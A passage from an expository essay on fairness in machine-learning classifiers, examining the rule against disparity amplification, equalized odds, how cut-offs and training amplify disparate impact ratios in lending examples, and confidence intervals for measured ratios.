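A classifier's gap can match the construct's gap even when its decisions don't depend on the construct. Suppose the bank approves 50% of women and 60% of men by lottery, and the same percentages would repay. Both gaps are 0.10, although no decision depended on whether the applicant would repay. In the final version of their paper, Yeom and Tschantz (2021) handle such cases with a stronger definition. They multiply the construct's gap by a number that measures how much the decision depends on the construct. For a yes-or-no construct, this number is the approval rate of people who would repay minus that of people who would not. With the 120 women and 150 men of the lending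 example, the lottery approves 56% of those who would repay and 55% of those who would not, a difference of 0.01. The definition therefore justifies a gap of only 0.001, far less than the bank's 0.10.

### Two assumptions about the labels

Applying the definition requires an assumption about the construct. Yeom and Tschantz take two possible assumptions from earlier work by Sorelle Friedler and others. Under "we're all equal", the construct is independent of the protected attribute, so any gap in the labels is an artefact of the labelling process. Under "what you see is what you get", the label matches the construct.

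They consider an assumption to support a test if every classifier that passes the test is free of amplification and a perfect classifier, which gets every decision right, also passes.

| Test | If the groups are equal on the construct | If the labels match the construct and base rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | No amplification, and a perfect classifier passes | No amplification, but a perfect classifier fails |
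| Equalized odds | Amplification is possible | No amplification, and a perfect classifier passes |
| Predictive parity | Amplification is possible | Amplification is possible |
| Calibration | Amplification is possible once a cut-off turns scores into decisions | The same |

People who agree that classifiers should not amplify disparities can still disagree about whether to require statistical parity or equalized odds, because they hold different beliefs about the labels.

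The last two tests fail for different reasons. A classifier has predictive parity if the people it approves repay at the same rate in both groups, and the people it refuses would also repay at the same rate in both groups. If 60% of men and 50% of women would repay, a bank could approve 99% of men and 1% of women, and choose the few refused men and approved women so that about 60% of the approved and 50% of the refused would repay in each group. It would pass the test even though the gap between its approval rates was almost as large as possible.

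For calibration, Yeom and Tschantz construct a case in which half of each group has the favourable label. In one version, every woman scores 0.50, about 98% of men score 0.51, and the remaining men, none of whom would repay, score 0. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but a cut-off between 0.50 and 0.51 approves nearly all the men and none of the women.

Statistical parity never amplifies a disparity, because its gap is zero, but it has a price when the groups really differ. Yeom and Tschantz measure accuracy as the average of the accuracy in the two groups, so that the larger group does not dominate. They prove that a classifier with statistical parity has an accuracy of at most

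1 − ½ × (gap in the construct)

Suppose 20% of women and 50% of men would repay a loan. The gap is 0.30, so the limit on average accuracy is 0.85. The bank could reach it by approving exactly the women who would repay. Parity then requires it to approve 20% of men too. Even if all of those men would repay, the bank refuses another 30% of men who would also have repaid. Its accuracy is 1 for women and 0.70 for men. The bank could instead approve half of each group, including everyone who would repay. Average accuracy would be the same, but the mistakes would now be loans to the 30% of women who are approved and would default.

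This is a ceiling on what a perfectly informed bank could achieve. A classifier that already makes many mistakes may be able to reach parity while losing far fewer than 15 points.

### Assumptions in between

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either assumption holds in practice. They therefore introduce a number α between 0 and 1 for the share of the label gap that reflects a real gap in the construct:

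gap in construct = α × gap in labels

The groups are equal on the construct when α = 0, and the gap in the labels is the right size when α = 1, even if some individuals are mislabeled. The matching test requires the gap in decisions to be at most α times the gap in the labels. When α = 1, this is the rule of Besse and colleagues with differences in place of ratios.

In the lending example, the gap in the labels is 0.10. If half of it is real, the selection rates may differ by at most 0.05. They differ by 0.20, which is more than the whole gap in the labels, so the classifier fails at every value of α.

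If α is set too high, the test passes classifiers that amplify the gap in the construct, and if it is set too low, the test limits accuracy. For example, if the labels have a gap of 0.30, all of it real, and a developer sets α to 0.5, accuracy can be at most 1 − ½ × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.925.

Developers cannot determine the right α from the training data, because they would need to observe the construct. Yeom and Tschantz would leave the choice to "social research and public dialogue". That is vague, but choosing an α at least requires developers to state a belief they would otherwise leave unstated. For example, a developer who compares a classifier with its raw labels has in effect chosen α = 1.

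### Equal error rates keep the ratio from falling

When the labels match the construct, equalized odds rules out amplification of the gap. The same is true of the ratio, and the proof takes a few lines. Let F be the false positive rate and D the true positive rate minus F, both the same in each group. For a group with base rate b, the identity for the selection rate becomes

F × (1 − b) + (F + D) × b = F + D × b

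With base rates b₀ and b₁, where b₀ is the lower, the classifier ratio is (F + D b₀)/(F + D b₁). Subtracting the data ratio, b₀/b₁, gives

F (b₁ − b₀) / [b₁ (F + D b₁)]

No factor in this expression is negative, because F and b₁ − b₀ are at least zero and F + D b₁ is the advantaged group's selection rate. So the classifier ratio cannot be below the data ratio. The two are equal only if F is zero or the base rates are equal.

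With the equal error rates used earlier for the bank (0.8 for true positives and 0.2 for false positives), F is 0.2, D is 0.6 and the classifier's ratio is 0.89, compared with 0.83 in the data. The ratio rises because F adds the same amount to both groups' selection rates. With no false positives, the selection rates would be 0.40 and 0.48, and the ratio would equal the data's 0.83.

Aghaei, Azizi and Vayanos (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Fair Decision Trees for Non-Discriminative Decision-Making*, prove a special case. If the labels satisfy statistical parity and the classifier's error rates are equal across groups, its decisions satisfy parity too.

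Under equalized odds, the difference between the two selection rates is D × (b₁ − b₀), or 0.06 in the example. This is smaller than the difference between the base rates unless D is 1, which means perfect prediction. Equalized odds therefore conflicts with base rate tracking, which requires the two differences to be equal. Stewart and colleagues prove that a scoring algorithm can satisfy both only if its scores are perfect or the base rates are equal. They state the same result for the ratio form of base rate tracking, but that version has an exception. If the bank approves 80% of the people who will repay in each group and nobody else, it satisfies equalized odds, and each group's selection rate is 0.8 times its base rate, so the ratio between the groups stays the same even though the predictions are imperfect and the base rates differ. The rule against amplification does not conflict with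 equalized odds because it allows a disparity to shrink.

The result also implies that if a classifier's ratio is below the data ratio, its error rates must differ between the groups. In the lending example, the bank's selection rates and base rates are therefore enough to show that women and men have different chances of approval among people who would repay, among people who would not, or both. However, a classifier can have very unequal error rates and still pass.

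### When the ratio and the gap disagree

Besse and colleagues compare ratios, and Yeom and Tschantz compare differences. The two comparisons can give opposite verdicts on the same classifier:

| | Women | Men | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Decisions | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

The ratio has fallen, so the classifier amplifies the disparity by Besse and colleagues' standard. But it passes Yeom and Tschantz's test with α = 1 because the gap has halved.

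If q is the men's rate and r is the ratio, the gap is q × (1 − r). The ratio and the gap therefore agree on whether a classifier amplifies the disparity whenever it selects men at their base rate. They can disagree when the classifier is much more selective or much more lenient than the labels. Classifiers often are, because a bank's funds or a firm's vacancies rarely match the number of suitable applicants.

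In this case the ratio seems to be the better measure. Suppose there are 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and the bank lends only to people who will repay. It approves 100 of the 300 creditworthy women (33%) and 250 of the 600 creditworthy men (42%). A creditworthy woman is less likely to be approved than a creditworthy man, but the gap doesn't reflect this because it shrinks whenever a lender approves few people of either sex.

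But the ratio can mislead when the bank approves many applicants. Suppose there are 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the labels show that 10% of the women and 20% of the men repay, and the bank approves 40% of the women and 60% of the men. The ratio rises from 0.50 in the labels to 0.67 in the decisions, while the gap doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points. If the bank approves everyone who will repay, it also approves 300 of the 900 women who will default (33%) and 400 of the 800 men who will (50%). The bank is more lenient with uncreditworthy men, but this time the approval ratio does not reflect this. The ratio of women's refusal rate to men's does, rising from 1.13 in the labels to 1.5 in the decisions.

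A perfect classifier has the same disparity as the labels on every measure, so premise 3 is equally true of ratios and gaps. The argument for the rule therefore gives no reason to prefer one over the other. When the two conflict, the error rates are more informative than either, provided the labels are sound.

### Low standards and biased labels

A classifier trained on very unequal data can satisfy the rule while being just as unequal. In the Adult data set, drawn from US census records, the favourable label is an income above $50,000, and the data ratio for women and men is 0.36. A lender that used this label as a proxy for creditworthiness and approved 30% of men would satisfy the rule if it approved 11% of women.

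Aghaei and colleagues mention a company that never promotes women, although they perform as well as the men. The ratio in the company's data is 0, and no classifier can have a ratio below 0. The rule therefore excludes no classifier when past discrimination was most complete.

Besse and colleagues also want the ratio to be close to 1 and present the comparison with the data as a minimum, so a low ratio in the data is itself a problem. This answers the objection that the rule endorses unequal data, but it also means that satisfying the rule is weak evidence of fairness.

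Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias preservation in machine learning*, object more broadly to treating historical labels as a neutral starting point. They call a fairness metric "bias preserving" if a classifier that copies its labels perfectly always satisfies it. Equalized odds is bias preserving, and so are 13 of the 20 metrics in a 2018 review. The rule against amplification is too, since a classifier that copies its labels perfectly has the same disparate impact ratio as the data.

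For example, if a hiring system's labels record whom a company hired in the past, they reflect the biases of past managers. Labels that record whether an employee passed probation can also be biased, though they seem more objective. An employee may fail because of a hostile workplace, and the records cover only people whom those same managers chose to hire.

In European Union law, once a claimant has shown a disparity that looks like indirect discrimination, the organisation must dispute or justify it. An employer who says only that its classifier is no worse than its past decisions has not justified those decisions. Wachter and colleagues argue that the law aims at substantive equality, which means taking account of the disadvantages that different groups start with. They suggest that relying on a bias-preserving metric where an unjustified disparity is already established could even give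 claimants initial evidence of discrimination.

The objection applies less strongly to the rule against amplification than to base rate tracking, because the rule doesn't require developers to preserve the data ratio and lets them move all the way to parity. But if the labels exaggerate the real difference between groups, the rule will pass some classifiers that amplify the real difference. Suppose women and men are equally able to repay, but the labels have a ratio of 0.60 because the bank pursued women more quickly for late payments. A classifier with a ratio of 0.70 passes, although none of its disparity reflects a difference in ability to repay.

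Labels can also understate a real difference, and then the rule gives a false alarm. Suppose 20% of one group and 50% of another have the construct, and a clerical process flips one label in ten at random. The equalized odds formula, with the clerical process in place of the classifier, gives the labels base rates of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.26 and 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.50. The noise therefore raises the ratio from 0.40 to 0.52. A classifier that predicted the construct correctly for everyone would have a ratio of 0.40, below the data ratio, so it would break the rule without amplifying any disparity in the construct.

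Whether the rule is too lenient or too strict depends on the direction of the bias in the data. Before relying on the comparison, a developer therefore needs some idea of how the labels were produced and whether that process was harsher on one group.

### Real differences, accuracy and past wrongs

Some disparities in decisions have a good basis. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of predicting physical strength, where a classifier that satisfied statistical parity for women and men would be too inaccurate to use. Wachter and colleagues note that EU law can accept physical requirements for firefighters for safety reasons, even though these requirements disadvantage some groups. Such cases are a reason not to demand a ratio close to 1 everywhere. The rule against amplification allows a low ratio when the labels support it, which is its main advantage over a fixed threshold such as four fifths.

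The objection from accuracy is harder to answer. Even with perfect labels, the most accurate classifier available may break the rule, because a cut-off can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in decisions. A bank could say that it aims to make as few mistakes as possible with the information it has, not to match a perfect classifier, and that aim may lead to a ratio below the data ratio. If this justifies the lower ratio, premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, because what is true of a classifier that makes no mistakes need not be true of one that makes many.

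*Mind the Gap* (2024) uses a causal model to draw a similar distinction. It divides a classifier's disparity into the part that comes from the true outcome and the part that the optimisation procedure adds, and it calls for more regulatory oversight because of the second part.

The best reply to the bank is that imperfect information leads to errors that harm somebody. When the ratio falls below the data ratio, the error rates are unequal, so some of that harm falls on people because of their group. A creditworthy woman may be refused a loan because the bank finds it hard to tell her apart from others who will default. A large gain in accuracy might justify this in some settings, but the bank should have to show the gain, which it can do by comparing the most accurate classifier with the most accurate one that satisfies the rule. If their accuracy differs by a fifth of a percentage point,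 the gain is a weak justification for breaking the rule.

Finally, some people may want a classifier to depart from the data to correct past wrongs. The ratio rule allows this, since it sets no upper limit beyond the advice to stay close to 1. Yeom and Tschantz's definition is less permissive because it uses the absolute size of the gap. If 50% of women and 60% of men would repay, and a lender approves 75% of women and 60% of men to make up for earlier exclusion, the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.15 and counts as amplification.

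Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge that it may be fair to amplify some disparities that benefit an oppressed group. They suggest that choosing a construct with the group's history in mind could sometimes avoid the conflict. For instance, an admissions office might consider what applicants achieved given the schools they attended. But they accept that no construct defined person by person can express a goal such as adequate representation, which concerns the group as a whole. Wachter and colleagues cite an example of such a goal in the policy of recruiting equal numbers of Catholic and Protestant police officers in Northern Ireland.

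### A warning sign

A classifier can clearly satisfy the rule and still be unfair. A lottery with different odds for women and men can pass, and so can any classifier trained on the records of a company that never promoted a woman. In an early draft, *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz describe their criterion as a way to incriminate a model, but not necessarily to absolve it.

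Following the rule is not strictly necessary either. A classifier that corrects for noise in the labels can break it without being unfair, and a large enough gain in accuracy might excuse a violation. Yeom and Tschantz think that avoiding disparity amplification "does better as a necessary condition", with exceptions. That seems right for their definition, which refers to the construct. The ratio rule is a little less reliable because it depends on the labels.

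The rule works well as a warning sign, though, because a violation means that the labels do not account for the whole disparity and that the classifier makes different errors about the two groups. The developer should then explain the violation, which may come from the learning algorithm, a mismatch between the label and the construct, or features that describe one group poorly. Yeom and Tschantz deliberately offer no algorithm for removing amplification, since they think that would treat the symptom instead of the cause. The bank in the lending example could raise its ratio to 0.83 by approving 12 more women at random, but it would still not know why its classifier had refused them.

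## How accurate classifiers come to amplify a disparity

A bank can lower the disparate impact ratio even when its labels are unbiased, its model is built correctly and it doesn't use anyone's sex. The main cause is the last step, where a cut-off turns probabilities into yes-or-no decisions. Training and the reuse of past decisions as labels can add to the effect.

### Accurate scores and a cut-off

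Suppose a second bank sorts its applicants into two bands. People in the high band repay with probability 0.8, and people in the low band with probability 0.2. The high band contains 40% of the men but only 15% of the women. The base rates are then 0.40 × 0.8 + 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.44 for men and 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29 for women, which gives a data ratio of 0.66. With equal numbers of women and men, three ways of deciding compare as follows:

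| | Women | Men | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who repay (the labels) | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.66 | |
| Approve everyone above 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.375 | 80% |
| Approve at random, with probability equal to the score | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 68% |
| Approve everyone above 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 36.5% |

A cut-off of 0.5 lowers the disparate impact ratio to 0.375. The scores are calibrated, since 80% of the women and 80% of the men in the high band repay, and the rule does not use sex. It is also the most accurate rule for these scores, because it predicts the more likely outcome for every applicant.

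The ratio falls because the rule rounds a probability of 0.8 up to 1 and a probability of 0.2 down to 0. Both groups have a 20% error rate, but wrongful denials make up more of the women's errors. Among all men, 8% get a loan and default, while 12% are denied a loan they would have repaid, so approvals fall 4 percentage points short of the men's base rate. Among all women, 3% get a loan and default, while 17% are denied a loan they would have repaid, so approvals fall 14 points short of the women's base rate. A creditworthy man has a 73% chance of approval, compared with 41% for a creditworthy woman.

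The gap between the groups grows from 15 points in the labels to 25 in the decisions, and the extra 10 points are the difference between the two shortfalls. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on automated scoring of English learners' answers, similarly breaks amplification down into classification errors. *Mind the Gap* instead subtracts each person's score from the decision and calls the result the margin complement, which here is +0.2 in the high band and −0.2 in the low band. It averages −0.04 for men and −0.14 for women, which match the two shortfalls.

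Calibration constrains only the scores. Yeom and Tschantz prove that, if the labels are sound, the gap between two groups' average calibrated scores equals the gap between their base rates. The average scores at this bank are 0.44 and 0.29, so the scores have the same disparity as the data. The additional disparity in the decisions comes from the cut-off.

The effect is largest when the features reveal nothing except the group. If 30% of women and 60% of men repay, and the bank can tell applicants apart only by sex or a proxy for it, every woman scores 0.3 and every man 0.6. A cut-off of 0.5 then rejects all the women and approves all the men, and the ratio drops from 0.5 to 0. This can happen even when the base rates are close. *Mind the Gap* gives the example of a company that used to hire 49% of women and 51% of men. The most accurate classifier for those records hires no women and all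 the men, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

### When a cut-off lowers the ratio and when it raises it

If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate. The average score also equals the group's selection rate averaged over all cut-offs between 0 and 1, because someone with a score of 0.8, for example, passes 80% of those cut-offs. The data ratio is therefore an average of the classifier's ratios at all cut-offs, weighted by the men's selection rate at each cut-off.

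At the second bank, cut-offs below 0.2 approve everyone and give a ratio of 1. Cut-offs between 0.2 and 0.8 give a ratio of 0.375, and higher cut-offs approve nobody. The first range has a weight of 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, and the second has a weight of 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24. The average is therefore (0.20 × 1 + 0.24 × 0.375)/0.44 = 0.66.

So unless the ratio is the same at every cut-off, some cut-offs must lower it below the data ratio and others must raise it above. In many cases the disadvantaged group's numbers drop off faster at higher scores, so the ratio falls steadily as the cut-off rises. Lenient cut-offs then give a ratio above the data ratio, and strict ones give a ratio below it. For example, if 60% of women and 90% of men repay and the features reveal only sex, a cut-off of 0.5 approves everybody and raises the ratio from 0.67 to 1. *Mind the Gap* calls such a rise bias amelioration.

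The pattern can reverse when the disadvantaged group's scores are more spread out. Suppose 30% of women score 0.9 and the rest 0.1, while 20% of men score 0.9 and the rest 0.4. The base rates are 0.34 and 0.50, a ratio of 0.68. A cut-off of 0.5 approves 30% of women and 20% of men, a ratio of 1.5. But a more lenient cut-off of 0.3 approves the same women and all the men, and the ratio falls to 0.3.

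In two situations, no cut-off can lower the classifier ratio below the data ratio. The first is perfect prediction, where every score is 0 or 1 and every cut-off reproduces the labels. In the second, creditworthy women have the same distribution of scores as creditworthy men, and women who would default have the same distribution as men who would default. Every cut-off then satisfies equalized odds, which keeps the classifier ratio at or above the data ratio, by the proof in the previous section. Amplification therefore requires features that help predict a person's group even among people with the same label. Scores that are calibrated within groups always do this when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

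*Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) reports that risk scores from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, show almost no amplification at nearly all cut-offs, despite large differences in false positive rates. The paper calls this unsurprising because the developers designed the tool to be calibrated by group. But the second bank's scores are also calibrated by group, so calibration cannot be the whole explanation, and the shape of the score distributions must also matter.

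### Choosing at random

A bank that approves each applicant with a probability equal to their score will, on average, approve each group at its base rate. This keeps the ratio at 0.66. The method also works when funds are short, because halving every probability halves both selection rates and leaves the ratio unchanged.

The lottery lowers accuracy. A high-band applicant gets a loan with probability 0.8 and repays with probability 0.8, so the decision is right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The probability is the same for the low band. The lottery also treats creditworthy people unequally, because a creditworthy man has a 64% chance of approval and a creditworthy woman has a 45% chance.

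*Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) studies the same choice on a large scale, using a commercial file of American voters. The vendor's model uses information such as name and address to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each race, and the file lists the most likely one. The step from probability to label is the same, although the prediction is not a favourable decision.

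Dong and colleagues compared predicted race with self-reported race for 6.4 million people in North Carolina, where voters can state their race. The predictions counted 28.2% fewer African Americans than the self-reports did. Errors in the probabilities accounted for 16.3 percentage points of this gap, and assigning each voter the most likely race accounted for the other 11.9. Assigning the most likely race also undercounted voters of colour in 48 of the 50 states, compared with the vendor's probabilities. In Hawaii, one of the two exceptions, the method overcounted Asian voters, who are the largest group there.

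Drawing each label at random in proportion to its probability removed the part of the error caused by picking the most likely race, but it cut accuracy from 0.844 to 0.776. Dong and colleagues then tried a joint rule, which assigns all the labels together so that the totals match the probabilities and as many individual labels as possible are right. Its accuracy was 0.841. They also proved that when the probabilities are right, some joint rule always does better than drawing at random.

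At the second bank, a joint rule would approve everyone in the high band, then approve applicants from the low band until it had approved 44% of men and 29% of women overall. Its accuracy would be 74.6%, which is better than the lottery's but 5 points below the cut-off's. Accuracy on the voter file fell by only 0.3 points, probably because many voters had two races with similar probabilities, so switching their label reduced accuracy very little. The bank has no such borderline cases. Its joint rule would also have to use sex explicitly, since it would approve one in fifteen low-band men and about one in six low-band women.

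Better prediction reduces amplification. Dong and colleagues prove that when a classifier's probabilities are calibrated, picking the most likely class can overcount a class by no more than the classifier's average error, which is the average probability it gave to wrong answers. This limit is zero when prediction is perfect.

### Scarce favourable labels

When few people have the favourable label, most scores lie below 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.5 is strict. Besse and colleagues say this partly explains the amplification they found in the Adult data, where only about 24% of people have the favourable label, a high income. All four of their models recognised low incomes more reliably than high ones, and the difference was greater among women.

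Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how far the most accurate classifier overpredicts the commoner class. In their model, each feature follows a bell curve among people with the favourable label and another of the same width among everyone else. The features are otherwise unrelated. All that matters about them is the distance D between the two classes, measured in standard deviations. If b is the base rate, the most accurate classifier selects a share

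b × Φ(D/2 + L/D) + (1 − b) × Φ(−D/2 + L/D), where L = ln(b/(1 − b))

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At a base rate of one half, L is zero and the share selected is exactly one half. As the base rate moves away from one half, or as D shrinks, the classifier relies more on the fact that one class is commoner and less on the features.

Leino and colleagues applied this to a single population, but the formula also works for each group separately if the classifier knows the group or can infer it. With base rates of 0.2 for women and 0.4 for men, the data ratio is 0.5, and the results are:

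| Distance D | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.0% | 39.6% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 16.0% | 38.4% | 0.42 |
| 1 | 6.1% | 32.5% | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 20.2% | 0.01 |

The most accurate classifier hardly changes the ratio when its features predict the label well, but it selects almost no women when they predict it poorly, because hardly any woman has features strong enough to outweigh her group's low base rate. If the classifier did not know the group and the features were equally distributed among women and men with the same label, the scarcity of positive labels would not lower the ratio.

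Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable, in the sense that any correction makes the predictions less accurate. They also found it in a real data set on drug consumption, where the distance between the classes was 0.86. The more common class contained 78% of the people, but a simple classifier based on the same assumptions assigned about 90% to it.

### Many weak features and too little data

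So far the scores have been as good as the features allow. A model that has not learned properly can amplify a disparity further, and Leino and colleagues identify one way this happens.

A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose one strong feature points towards each class, while hundreds of weak features all point slightly towards the same class. Each weak feature should have a very small weight. But when training data are limited, stochastic gradient descent, a common method that adjusts weights in small steps using a few examples at a time, tends to make these weights too large. Because the weak features all point the same way, the errors add up.

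Leino and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 1,000 weak features. Half the cases belonged to each class, so the most accurate classifier would have predicted each class equally often, but the trained model put about 74% of cases in the class the weak features favoured. In related tests, this imbalance shrank as the training set grew. It also depended on the training method. A support vector machine (another kind of linear classifier) showed the same bias when trained with stochastic gradient descent but little when trained with a different algorithm.

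Unlike the effect of scarce labels, this effect can be removed without losing accuracy. Leino and colleagues studied a neural network that had learned to predict whether people had rated a face as attractive. When they kept only the most influential features, overprediction of the more common class fell from 7.7 points to 0.2, and accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%.

Their measure is how often the model predicts the more common class among everyone, so it doesn't directly give a ratio between groups. But if the more common class is refusal, the extra refusals act much like a stricter cut-off. They will affect women more if, among applicants the bank would otherwise approve, a larger share of women than men are close to the cut-off, or if the weak features are more common among women.

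### Unequal group sizes

A model trained on many men and few women mostly learns what predicts repayment among men. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) models this effect. Training minimises a total error L = L₁ + L₀, where L₁ comes from the majority and L₀ from the minority. If the minority is small and its data vary little, L₀ hardly affects the total. The paper proves that each solution for the full data is then close to a solution for the majority's data alone, called a stereotypical predictor.

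The two models may have similar parameters and still treat the minority differently. Gradient descent tends to get close to the stereotypical model first and then slow down, because the remaining error comes mostly from the minority and produces only a small gradient. In one experiment, a neural network learned to sort images into two classes, and the minority made up about 3% of the data. Starting from the stereotypical model, the network needed an average of 469 more passes through the data to adjust to the minority, although its parameters changed by only 0.6%. Bachoc and colleagues describe a few hundred passes as standard for training, so a developer could easily stop too early.

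A rule fitted to men may refuse too many women or approve too many, so the ratio could move either way. The rule will refuse too many if it penalises something that matters less for women. For instance, a gap in employment might predict default among men but not among women who have taken parental leave. In *BRIDGE the Gap*, English learners are the smaller group, and the model learns the threshold for a high score mainly from other students' answers. The paper predicts that this will widen the difference in high scores between the two groups.

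Unequal group sizes do not always cause the amplification. When Besse and colleagues removed about half the men from the Adult data to match the number of women, the ratios stayed much the same. Women were about a third of the original data, a far larger share than the 3% in the image experiment. Balancing the groups also leaves their base rates unchanged, so it does not address the effect of the cut-off.

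### Model size and regularisation

In *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024) study how a model's size affects groups differently. Their theory covers ridge regression, a linear model regularised by a penalty on large weights, and a version of it that imitates a simple neural network. They train a separate model for each group and use the difference between the groups' prediction errors as their baseline, instead of the data ratio. If the difference is larger when one model is trained on both groups, that joint model has amplified the disparity.

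Amplification can happen even when the groups are equally large. In one set of simulations with three features for every four training examples, models with more parameters than examples generally amplified the difference in error between groups, and models with fewer generally reduced it. With a strong regularisation penalty or a short training time, a model trained on both groups had a difference in error close to that between models trained on each group separately. Weakening the penalty increased amplification in the large models and reduced the difference further in the small ones. There is therefore no general rule that bigger models are less fair or that more regularisation helps.

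Subramonian and colleagues also trained neural networks on images of red and green digits after randomly changing the labels of 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. When they trained a separate model for each colour, the error rates were very different because the green model learned from noisier labels. A single model trained on both colours had similar error rates for each, since it could apply what it had learned from the red digits to the green ones.

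These results do not carry over directly to the disparate impact ratio. Subramonian and colleagues measure how far a model's predictions are from the best possible ones. The second bank's scores are the best possible for its features, so this error is zero for both women and men, but the bank's ratio still falls from 0.66 to 0.375. Their theory covers the effect of errors in the scores, which adds to any effect of the cut-off.

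Regularisation can also change the effective cut-off, because a penalty typically pulls scores towards their overall average. If the average is 0.365, as at the second bank, and the penalty halves every score's distance from it, an applicant needs an original score of 0.635 to reach the bank's cut-off of 0.5, which makes the cut-off stricter in effect. Where favourable labels are common and the average is above 0.5, the same penalty makes the cut-off more lenient.

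### When decisions become the next round's labels

Some organisations use their past decisions as labels, as in the earlier hiring example. If a classifier made those decisions, its amplified disparity sets the data ratio for the next classifier.

Suppose the second bank does this. In the new records, everyone in the high band has the favourable label and everyone in the low band has the unfavourable one. The next classifier learns this pattern perfectly and makes the same decisions. The ratio drops from 0.66 to 0.375 in the first round and then stays there.

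An auditor who arrived in the second round would find nothing wrong, because the classifier would appear to be 100% accurate and its ratio would equal the data ratio, which satisfies the rule against amplification. The auditor could detect the change only by comparing the data with the original repayment records. Mixing in some real outcomes would help only partly. If half the labels came from repayment and half from earlier decisions, the data ratio would be 0.22/0.42 = 0.52, and the auditor would see amplification but underestimate it.

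For the ratio to keep falling, something must introduce new uncertainty or a new disadvantage in each round. One possibility is that each classifier predicts the previous decisions imperfectly, for instance because it lacks some of the information its predecessor used. The formula from Leino and colleagues' model gives an idea of the speed. Start with base rates of 0.2 and 0.4, and assume that in every round the features separate the previous round's approvals from its refusals with a distance of 2:

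| Round | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 20.0% | 40.0% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 16.0% | 38.4% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 36.5% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 8.0% | 34.3% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 4.5% | 31.8% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 29.0% | 0.07 |

No single round changes the ratio dramatically, but after five rounds it is less than a seventh of its original value. The assumption is artificial because a new classifier can often reproduce an old one's decisions almost exactly, in which case the ratio would fall much more slowly or stop falling. Base rates above one half would instead rise towards one, the point at which everyone is approved.

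A cut-off that becomes stricter in each round would also tend to lower the ratio, at least where raising it excludes a larger proportion of the remaining women than of the remaining men. A change in the applicants would do the same. Suppose that refusals discourage women from building a credit history, and the share of women in the second bank's high band shrinks by a tenth in each round while the men's share stays the same. After five rounds, the classifier ratio has fallen from 0.375 to 0.22, and the ratio in actual repayment from 0.66 to 0.58. Part of the disparity that the bank helped to create now looks like a real difference between women and men.

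Missing outcomes make the disparity harder to correct, because a bank sees whether people repay only if it lends to them. The bank lends to none of the low-band women, so it would never find out if their chance of repaying rose from 0.2 to 0.6. It would go on approving 15% of women even though 63% would now repay. Approving some low-band applicants at random would reveal the change, but it would lead to more defaults if nothing had changed.

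## Statistical uncertainty in a measured ratio

The ratios in the previous section came from known probabilities, but an auditor has only a sample of decisions. If a bank approves 20 of 50 women and 30 of 60 men, the disparate impact ratio is 0.80. Two more approvals among the women would raise it to 0.88, and two fewer would lower it to 0.72. An error in the men's rate also matters, especially when that rate is low. An error of one percentage point hardly changes a denominator of 50%, but it can double a denominator of 1% or reduce it to zero.

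Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, point out that this uncertainty matters only when generalising beyond the people measured. If the bank used its classifier only once, on these 110 people, the ratio was 0.80 and has no statistical uncertainty. Usually, though, we want to know how the classifier will treat future applicants, and 0.80 is only an estimate of the ratio among them.

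### An interval for the ratio

The usual method works with the ratio's natural logarithm, which turns a division into a subtraction. If p₀ and p₁ are the selection rates and a₀ and a₁ are the numbers of people selected, the standard error of the log ratio is

SE = √[(1 − p₀)/a₀ + (1 − p₁)/a₁]

For the 110 applicants, the standard error of the log ratio is √(0.6/20 + 0.5/30) = 0.216. The logarithm of 0.80 is −0.223, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.647 to 0.200. Exponentiating these endpoints gives an interval of 0.52 to 1.22 for the ratio, so the bank may be approving women at about half the men's rate, or more often than men. Intervals computed this way contain the true ratio in about 95% of samples. With a hundred times as many people and the same rates, the interval is 0.77 to 0.83.

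The formula divides by the number of people selected, so a large group does not help much if the bank selects few of its members. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, a ratio of 0.80 has these intervals:

| Women selected | Men selected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 500 | 0.73 to 0.88 |
| 80 | 100 | 0.60 to 1.06 |
| 8 | 10 | 0.32 to 2.02 |

The lending example from the start, with 48 of 120 women and 90 of 150 men approved, has a ratio of 0.67 and an interval of 0.52 to 0.86. This interval is enough to show that the classifier favours men, but not that its ratio is below 0.8.

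### The delta method and a test against a chosen level

Besse and colleagues use the delta method to derive a confidence interval for the ratio. They write the ratio as a function of four sample averages: the shares of people who are women, men, approved women and approved men. In a large sample, the errors in these averages are approximately jointly normal, by the central limit theorem. The function is smooth, so small errors in the averages change the ratio almost linearly, and the ratio's error is approximately a sum of those errors weighted by the function's partial derivatives. A weighted sum of jointly normal errors is also normal. Therefore, if T is the measured ratio, DI the true ratio, n the sample size and σ a number calculated from the four shares, √n (T − DI)/σ approaches a standard normal distribution as n grows.

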